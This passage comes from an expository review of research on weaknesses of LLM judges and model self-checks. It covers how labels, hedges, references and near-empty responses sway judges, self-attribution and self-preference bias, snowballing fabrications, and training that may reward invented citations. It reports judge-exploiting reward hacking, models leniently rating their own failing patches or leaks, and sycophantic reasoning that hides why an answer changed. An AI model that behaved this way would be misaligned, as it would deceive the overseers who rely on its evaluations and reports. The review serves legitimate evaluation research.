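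When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for bias in the material given to a judge, each identified authority bias in 84% of the cases that contained it. So a strong model can often notice that a reference might sway a judge, but this doesn't show whether the reference exists. A judge that discounted every reference would also discount genuine ones.

### References that lowered the score

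Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to raise a model's score by adding genuine references to its answers, but this lowered the score instead. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In one version, the researchers sorted the questions into 11 broad topics and ended each answer with a list of reputable sources on its topic. In the other, they found five to seven references related to GPT-4's own answer and spread them through the text. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the score fell by 49% in the first version and 48% in the second. The judge often labelled the references "unnecessary" and listed them as a reason for marking the answer down.

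In another test, the researchers changed one important fact in each of a different model's answers, and the score from the same judge fell by only 13%. The judge therefore seems to have scored down true references more than false statements. Although the references did not raise its scores, this gives little reassurance that it can detect fabrication.

The two studies may have reached different results for several reasons. Ye and colleagues did not test GPT-4o mini as a judge, and the judges they did test differed a great deal from one another. Both judge prompts that Feuer and colleagues print ask for concise answers, whereas the one in *Justice or Prejudice?* asks for detail and tells the judge to ignore length. But the request for concision can't fully explain the difference, because shortening the answers as much as possible lowered their score by 63%. GPT-4o mini may have marked answers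 down more for text that looked out of place than for length.

Placement probably mattered little in Feuer and colleagues' study, since a list at the end and references throughout the text did about equal damage. The number of references and how well they fitted are more plausible causes. A generator can invent a reference to match any claim, as Ye and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to do. Genuine references have to be found, and those on the appended lists were not always relevant to the answer. An invented reference can therefore seem more relevant than a real one to a judge that cannot open either.

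Neither study compared genuine and invented references directly. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) did so in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, with 220,564 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. In the seven models they tested, both kinds of citation increased hallucination compared with no citation. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, so the effect is not limited to models believing false claims that come with a source. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference, and claims about law were less affected than others. The experiment measured hallucination, not judges' verdicts, but it suggests that a citation can influence a model even when the cited work does not exist.

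Some of the changed verdicts in Ye and colleagues' test may have been penalties like those GPT-4o mini imposed, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Neither study supports the claim that adding a reference reliably makes a judge favor an answer.

### Labels for source and date

A label can make an answer look more authoritative without changing its text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a sentence about each response to the judge's prompt, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." Using 100 pairs of answers to questions that called for an explanation and 100 pairs of short stories, they swapped the labels and measured how often the judge chose the first response.

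On the explanatory questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% when they were reversed. Dates affected Gemini 2.5 Flash less, with the same reversal lowering its rate from 58% to 42%. But on the stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when they were reversed.

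These are net changes, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out, and the judges may have changed more verdicts than the figures show. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could easily be noise in a set of 100 pairs.

Preferring an expert's answer can be reasonable if an expert really wrote it, but the judge had no way to check the label. A generator could make a similar claim inside its answer, such as "in my twenty years as a cardiologist". The experiment did not test whether a judge would give such a claim the same weight as a label in its prompt.

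The judges did not mention the labels in their explanations in any condition. They credited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The prompt asked only for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which may have discouraged the judges from mentioning anything else. But a developer reading these explanations would have found no sign that the labels affected the verdicts. Added references are easier to spot in the explanations, because they are part of the answer and a judge can cite them as a merit or a fault, as GPT-4o mini did.

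### Recording evidence before scoring

One remedy for a judge that often reaches a verdict before finding reasons is to make it collect evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge read a document and two summaries, then chose the better summary or declared a tie. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so they were similar in quality. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

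The researchers varied only the labels:

- Blind showed no labels.
- Truth presented the first summary as the work of a language model and the second as the work of an older summarising program.
- Flip swapped those labels.
- Placebo attached credible-looking badges that carried no information.
- Reveal-After showed the flipped labels, took a verdict, then gave the correct labels and asked again.

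When the judges gave a verdict directly, they never declared a tie, though the prompt allowed one. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the first summary.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
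| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges split roughly evenly between the two summaries without labels, but strongly favoured one with labels. Even the uninformative badges had this effect, although they pushed Qwen2.5-7B towards the second summary.

It is harder to tell what the judges were responding to. A judge that trusted the labels should have switched sides when they were swapped, but every judge still favoured the first summary under Flip. The paper's main text reports almost no movement towards the side that the false labels favoured, while an appendix describes the same counts as strong evidence that judges followed them. Under Reveal-After, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts once they saw the correct labels. Mistral-7B changed 76%, although it had chosen the first summary every time under both Truth and Flip. Perhaps any correction would have made it reconsider.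 The safest conclusion is that labels of any kind can change these judges' verdicts on nearly equal summaries.

The results for explanations are weaker. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the wording of the explanation moved from the Blind version. They report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. By their formula, a distance above 0.5 means the two texts point in opposing directions, which would be surprising for two defences of the same verdict. They also scored each explanation 1 if its wording was closer to the favoured label and 0 if closer to the other. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, so even its explanations leaned towards the favoured label less than half the time.

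The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It then scores each summary using only these notes, which it can no longer change. Finally, it adds up the scores to reach a verdict. With this method, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of Blind comparisons, and adding labels barely changed the results. Gemma-2-9B, for example, preferred the first summary 34 times out of 1,000 without labels and 39 times under Truth. Under Reveal-After, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

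Asking the judge to consider the same four criteria without first committing to its evidence worked much less well. This version produced many ties under Blind, but under Truth Gemma-2-9B still preferred the first summary 680 times and the second only 105. It also did worse than a direct verdict when the researchers padded a summary with redundant text or made its tone more assertive. These edits moved 8% to 14% of its verdicts towards the altered summary, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and at most 2% for Proof-Before-Preference. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference it already has.

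However, a judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on pairs that really are equal, so these results do not show that Proof-Before-Preference can still recognise a better answer. The judge also had the document in its prompt and could quote from it, an advantage that judges of factual answers often lack. If a judge has only the answer itself, it can quote an invented citation as evidence.

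### Hedged answers

Invented support would have a further advantage if judges marked down honest uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. In the first part of the study, the judge received a question, a reference answer and one response, and classified the response as correct or incorrect.

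GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plainly worded and 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Llama-3-70B's rate fell by only 3 points, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. Human judges' accuracy was nearly the same on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%), though they assessed only 100 items of each kind.

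GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, with its false acceptance rate falling from 17.9% to 11.4%. Expressions of confidence did not help wrong answers, which it accepted 16.7% of the time. The judges generally preferred plain statements to confident ones, and confident ones to hedged ones. A generator would therefore gain more from removing hedges than from adding expressions of confidence.

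When GPT-4o was shown the reference answer, it still accepted hedged correct answers far more often than unhedged wrong ones. Without a reference answer, a weaker judge could favor the wrong answer. In the second part of the study, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. Llama-3-8B chose the correct one 77.0% of the time when neither was hedged, but only 46.8% when only the correct one was hedged. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's responses to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers hedged the stronger model's responses.

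Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer contains something that can be right or wrong. An experiment could measure the rates in the worked example by giving a judge several responses to a question the generator cannot answer, including "I don't know", a bare wrong answer, and the same wrong answer with an invented source. None of the studies here makes that comparison. The penalty for hedging suggests that some judges would penalize abstention heavily, but it does not show by how much.

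### Answers with almost nothing in them

Judges can wrongly accept a response even when it offers no support. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer, and a response that consisted of a punctuation mark, a blank space or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The judge had to say whether the response matched the reference answer, and every acceptance was an error because the responses contained no answer.

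On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the response "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, Llama-3-70B 73.0% and GPT-4o 28.9%. OpenAI's o1 accepted it 3.4% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. Larger models sometimes accepted such responses more often than smaller ones. Across ten of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate averaged 51.4%, compared with 9.0% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Even a model trained specifically as a verifier accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics test.

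These judges had a source of correct information in the prompt, so a lack of facts does not explain their errors. A verifier needs correct information and must also use it. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt greatly reduced the problem. This may be because a model that sees the question starts solving it instead of assessing the response, though the result does not establish this. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse.

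Retraining the judge worked better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, although the larger one still accepted some punctuation marks about 5% of the time on one test set. The smaller judge's agreement with human graders remained high. This training suits near-empty responses because a judge can recognise them from the text alone. It would be harder to apply to invented citations, since a convincing one looks just like a real one.

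### From a weak judge to a generator that exploits it

Most of the judges in these experiments are now old. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among the most recent, date from 2025. The 2026 studies do not show how newer large models judge, because Tapwal and colleagues used small models and Khurana and colleagues did not measure judges' verdicts. There is some reason to expect newer judges to do better, since Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 rejected nearly all the near-empty responses. But GPT-4o was one of the judges most affected by both hedging and invented references, so a judge's general ability does not reliably predict how it will respond to the appearance of support.

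Even a perfect measurement of a current judge would not show whether a generator would learn to exploit its weaknesses. In nearly all these tests, the researchers or a helper model added the reference, label or hedge. The tests therefore provide evidence about the judge's false acceptance rate, but not about the generator's propensity to add such features itself, so exposure is also unknown. A weakness that looks minor in a test could matter a great deal if the generator triggers it in half its answers.

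Failed attempts to fool a judge don't show that it is safe, either. Feuer and colleagues tried two ways of adding references, and both lowered the score. Reinforcement learning would try many more, so a generator might find a kind of reference that the same judge rewards, or a weakness that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues discovered the near-empty responses only because a model they were training against a judge had collapsed into producing them. That model learned to exploit the judge's weakness by writing almost nothing. Training experiments are needed to test whether models also learn to invent support.

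## How models judge their own answers

In most of the experiments above, the judge read text that a researcher or another model had written. In a self-check, the model has usually just written the answer itself, and the answer is still in the conversation as its own earlier message. This may change the verdict.

### Rating one's own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge the same work differently when the conversation presents it as their own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their code-correctness task, a model received a report of a real software fault and the relevant files, and wrote a patch to fix it. The researchers then ran the software project's tests to see whether the patch worked. Separately, they asked for a rating of its correctness in three settings:

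- In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with no author named.
- In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single response.

They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

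When GPT-5 rated patches it had written, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. It therefore misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of passing and failing patches when it saw them afresh, and about 11 in 100 when it rated each patch in the response that contained it. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for failing patches. These figures are for GPT-5 alone, though all ten models showed the bias in at least some tasks.

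Khullar and colleagues use "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In the coding tasks, the large shifts came when a model had really written the patch and the patch also appeared in one of its own turns. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's. In new conversations about insecure patches, telling a model that it or another model had written the patch typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

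Missing information cannot explain this result, because the fault report and the patch were the same in every setting, and in the baseline they were enough for GPT-5 to rank the patches almost perfectly. Self-attribution bias is therefore a separate problem from the limit described in the information argument. Copying the answer into a new conversation before asking for a verdict is a simple partial remedy. A developer could easily miss the need for it, because the self-check would look as good as the baseline when tested on code by other authors.

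Some of the shifts in other tasks were larger. The researchers led models to write insecure patches by planting comments in code files. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated code security made no consistent difference.

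The bias does not extend to everything labelled as a model's own work. Given essays they had not written, seven of the ten models on average judged the essays more harmful when the conversation attributed the essays to them. The tasks were also short and simple, and none involved an invented source. Until someone repeats the experiment with citations, which would be easy, the coding result is only indirect evidence about fabricated support.

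### Preference for one's own text

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, in which a model favours its own outputs over those of other models. Experiments on self-attribution show the judge the same text in different conversations. To measure self-preference, researchers instead keep the conversation fixed and change whose text the judge sees, so any bias must come from the text. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own summaries of news articles.

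A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later studies have used tasks with known results. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write answers and judge their own and one another's. For each verdict, the judge decided whether an answer met a single requirement that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or passing a certain code test. The researchers measured each judge's false acceptance rate, which is the share of failed requirements that it marked as met. They then divided each judge's rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models.

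On the programming tests, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models, and close to or below 1 for several others. On the simpler writing requirements, nearly every ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio may be high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures.

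Misunderstanding could also explain ratios like these. A model fails the problems it misunderstands, and the same misunderstanding may stop it from seeing that the answer is wrong, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for task difficulty, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that much of the effect in earlier work disappears under a stricter control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior to a rival's and recorded how strongly the judge still favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and repeated the test. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

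On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.3% of its vote, 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5%, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points after accounting for its support for other models' inferior answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results remained statistically significant after this adjustment.

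A model that checks its own answers has a high false acceptance rate whether it favors its own work or misunderstands the question, because it also judges its answers to questions it misunderstood. The cause therefore matters less for deciding whether to trust a self-check than for choosing a remedy. If the judge misunderstands the question, another model of similar ability will too, and swapping judges will achieve little. In Pombal and colleagues' study of writing requirements, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and the main benefit came from including good judges.

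### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's message

A model can also fail to correct an error that it would easily correct for a user. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own response, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

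1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model that reached the correct answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after the same error in its own response would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

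The experiment measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked to judge its answer. Tsui inserted the errors to be sure that the models were able to correct them, so the result differs from self-attribution bias, which was strongest for work the model had actually produced. The two conditions also differ in more than authorship, because the model gets a new turn to respond only when the error is in the user's message. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the roles in the conversation and does not claim that it depends on whom the model identifies as the author.

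Training data is a likely cause of the blind spot. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction, while in two collections written by reasoning models, it contains 30 to 170 such words. Training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, and just adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. But every item in the test contained an error, so the test did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

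The gains are much smaller for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that models had made on mathematics and factual questions and had left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Moving an answer to a new conversation can remove a bias against correcting it, but that bias was not the only obstacle for most natural errors in this test.

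### Invented steps in support of a wrong answer

Researchers had seen models justify their own wrong answers some years earlier. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. Asked in a separate session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

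The invented factorisation is a fabricated reasoning step used as a justification. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the models answering before they had worked through the problem. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then wrote an explanation that fitted the answer. The researchers asked 500 questions about prime numbers, 500 about where United States senators had studied, and 500 about connecting flights. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of them correctly, but in a new session it rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

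These rates may overstate how well models check themselves. The follow-up questions concerned only false claims, so the correct answer was always no, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The questions were also narrower than a request to check an answer. "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" identifies the doubtful step, whereas Schwartz asked ChatGPT only whether *Varghese* was real. The flight questions also listed every available flight, so the model could check those claims against the prompt.

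Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, including all those about senators. But the models still built on mistakes once they had made them. When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, about 95% of its errors contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, later extended the idea to long factual answers, splitting them into separate claims and checking whether sources supported each one. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim than when it followed a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. In the largest model, the rate after an unsupported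 claim was about 50%.

Part of this pattern could arise because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti found that it held within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so differences between topics can't fully explain it, but differences within a topic still could. The title also overstates the problem in large models. On one set of questions, the rate of unsupported claims in Qwen3 32B rose by about 150% from the start of an answer to the end, from 11% to about 28%. The smallest model's rate rose by only 14%, but it was much higher throughout, going from 63% to about 72%.

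Semantic entropy is a common way to detect fabrication without sources. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. A wide spread is a sign of guessing. The most important finding for self-checks is that, in Chakrabarti's data, this signal was about 30% weaker on the later claims in a run of unsupported ones than on the first, although the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. Once a false premise is in the text, the model may continue from it with little variation between answers, so a check that relies on variation will miss much of what follows.

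### Wrong arguments from other models

Just as models tend to build on earlier text, they can be swayed by someone else's argument. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on probability problems in which intuition tends to mislead. Average accuracy was 59% with no suggestion in the prompt. The researchers then added a wrong opinion, presented as the user's own. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 11% when the opinion was a bare wrong answer, by 7% when the same answer came with a flawed argument the researchers had written, and by 34% when the opinion was a wrong solution that one of the models had produced earlier.

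The third version's larger effect doesn't establish that models find model-written arguments especially persuasive, because the wrong answers also differed. In the first two versions, the wrong answer was one that a person would typically give. In the third, it came with the solution of the best-performing model that had failed the problem, so a capable model had already found it plausible. The answer, the argument or both might account for the larger effect. There were also only 20 misleading problems. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection, and no model was immune.

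This is deference to the user, since the prompt never said that a model had written the solution. It still matters for automated checking, because many systems have one model criticise another's answer and pass the criticism back in the user's message. If the criticism is wrong but plausible, the model being criticised may abandon a correct answer.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied the arguments a model writes after someone suggests an answer. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with known answers and a similar number of opinion questions. In some prompts, the user or a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. On factual and mathematical questions that a model had answered correctly without the suggestion, reasoning step by step usually made it less likely to switch to a suggested wrong answer. With the professor's suggestion,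 Qwen2.5 7B switched 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% of the time when it reasoned first. For o3-mini, the rate fell from 22% to 12%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, it rose from 16% to 25%.

When the three open models still gave in, their reasoning often hid the suggestion's influence. On questions with known answers, the reasoning most often supported one answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, it contained a false calculation or an invented fact that supported the suggestion. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the advantages of the favoured option. Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, but, as in the *Mata* exchange, the text alone cannot establish intent. A careful judge could catch an abrupt change of conclusion, but a one-sided argument is harder to detect because every statement in it may be true.

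Neither study tested whether models defer to their own earlier arguments, because Avena and colleagues presented a model's text as the user's, and Feng and colleagues presented only a suggestion. Together with Khullar and colleagues' results, the two studies suggest that a checker can be too lenient with its own work and also too easily swayed by others.

### Asking about a suspect reference

Self-checks can catch a good deal of fabrication without any source if the questions are well chosen. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked several models to each list five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics. The researchers searched the web for each exact title and counted it as fabricated if nothing came up. Human experts agreed with this method on at least 99 of 100 titles. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's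 titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's were fabricated.

The researchers then had each model check its own titles in new sessions. They asked directly whether the work existed, repeating the question ten times with some randomness in the replies, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. They also tested each title indirectly by asking who the authors were in three separate sessions, then having the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. The names should stay the same if the model saw a real paper in training and vary if it is inventing them.

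For GPT-4, direct questions reached an AUROC of 0.887 and indirect questions 0.878, so either method would rank a real title above a fabricated one in about 88% of pairs. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Combining the two gave the best result for every model, but the smaller Llama models did poorly with all the methods.

These checks fail when a fabricated title closely resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times for its authors, it named Hillier and Lieberman each time, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many of the fabricated titles combined parts of existing ones, so this kind of error is not rare. Direct questions were less reliable for titles that merely sounded likely, such as a survey of a topic that nobody had surveyed.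 A model may also recognise a real paper but be unable to name its authors, in which case an indirect check would wrongly reject the paper.

Willison's repeated requests for a summary of *Varghese* worked like an indirect question, and the inconsistent replies were better evidence of whether the case was real than ChatGPT's confident "yes" to Schwartz. But consistency shows only that a model reliably associates certain names with a title. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that if the goal is only to detect false references, checking an index of publications is more accurate.

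### Checking an answer without seeing it

If a draft answer biases the check, one remedy is to hide the draft. In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft based on those answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a senator who studied at the University of Pennsylvania, but in a separate session it gave the correct college, Bowdoin. A check question about where Hale studied, answered without the draft in view, could therefore lead the model to remove the false claim. Hiding the draft would not help if the model consistently misremembered Hale's college.

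Chain-of-Verification requires several calls to the model for each answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to carry out a similar check within a single response. They call the method VeriFY and built its training examples from trivia questions in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a check question that approaches the same fact from another angle, for example by rephrasing it or asking about something it implies.
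3. The model answers the check question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the check question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model decides whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise it ends with an abstention.

Some of these examples contain false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY therefore leaves them in the text but does not train the model to produce them. In a stricter version called span masking, training also ignores everything before the last false answer.

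Gemma 2 9B was tested on new trivia questions. Knowledge probing, a rival method, trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains when they disagree.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
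| VeriFY with span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

VeriFY reduced wrong answers and lost few correct ones. The paper's headline figure is a 9.7% to 53.3% reduction in hallucination, but its detailed trivia results imply larger relative reductions, from 34% to 76% across eight models with span masking. For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY did only slightly better than self-consistency, so the main benefit was avoiding repeated sampling. Its advantage was much larger for some small models. Llama 3.2 3B kept 62.4% correct answers with VeriFY but only 32.1% with self-consistency, because it was poor at judging whether its sampled answers agreed.

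The trained model consults no outside sources when it answers, but its training did use outside facts. Altinisik and colleagues compared the answers with a key and kept only examples in which a correct first answer passed the consistency check or a wrong one failed it. This removed every case in which the model was consistently wrong, so the model was trained on examples in which agreement always meant a right answer and disagreement a wrong one.

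When the trained Gemma 2 9B chose to answer trivia questions rather than abstain, about 12% of its answers were wrong. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions that often require combining two facts, about 46% were wrong, compared with 56% for the original model. The benefit was also largely limited to the model that had produced the training examples. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on examples from Gemma 2 2B, it rarely abstained and its answers were no more accurate than before. The training seems to teach a model to recognize its own uncertainty, which helps only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong.

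### What learned confidence measures

To see what models learn when they are trained to assess themselves, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering. The researchers compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how strongly it concentrated on any one option:

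C = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. C is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The two quantities can differ greatly. If a model gives 95% probability to one wrong option out of four and divides the rest equally, its consistency is about 0.82 while its accuracy is under 2%.

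Before training, the confidence that models stated as a number had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training had not covered, but results differed between subjects. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model consistently chose a wrong option on many of these questions, and was highly confident in many of those answers. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

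The arithmetic test was much more like its training questions than the medical test was like its own. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency there too. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models learned a general way of estimating how consistent their own answers are, which carried over to new subjects, and a record of how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which did not.

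The study did not test self-checking directly, because its fairly small models answered without step-by-step reasoning and never reviewed a finished answer. But it describes the same weakness that GPT-4 showed when it consistently attributed a nonexistent book to Hillier and Lieberman. A model can repeat a false association as consistently as a true one, in which case consistency doesn't distinguish them. A developer who used this kind of confidence to filter answers in a new subject would discard many low-confidence answers, some of them correct, and keep the errors that the model makes every time.

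## What models learn when an automated judge sets the reward

The main evidence on whether training teaches models to invent citations comes from models that developers had already trained. In smaller experiments, researchers have trained models against judges with known weaknesses and measured which behaviors spread.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

A language model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Developers then train it further in several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning.

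*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether these stages teach models to invent sources. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before querying any model, so a chance finding could not later be presented as a prediction. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known works, and another third concerned real but rarely cited works, which a model had probably not memorised. The rest had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave was invented.

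The study used twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of models. They came from three open model families (Tülu 3 in two sizes, and OLMo 2), with a base model and three later stages from each. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One gave the question alone, one asked for at least two citations, one told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. Databases and a language model with web search helped to identify these citations.

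Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate of the post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%, but lowered the base models' rate from 9.0% to 0.8%. The base models had lower rates because they seldom cited anything, and mostly stopped citing altogether when asked for citations, not because they were more careful. Across all the prompts, 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from the final version.

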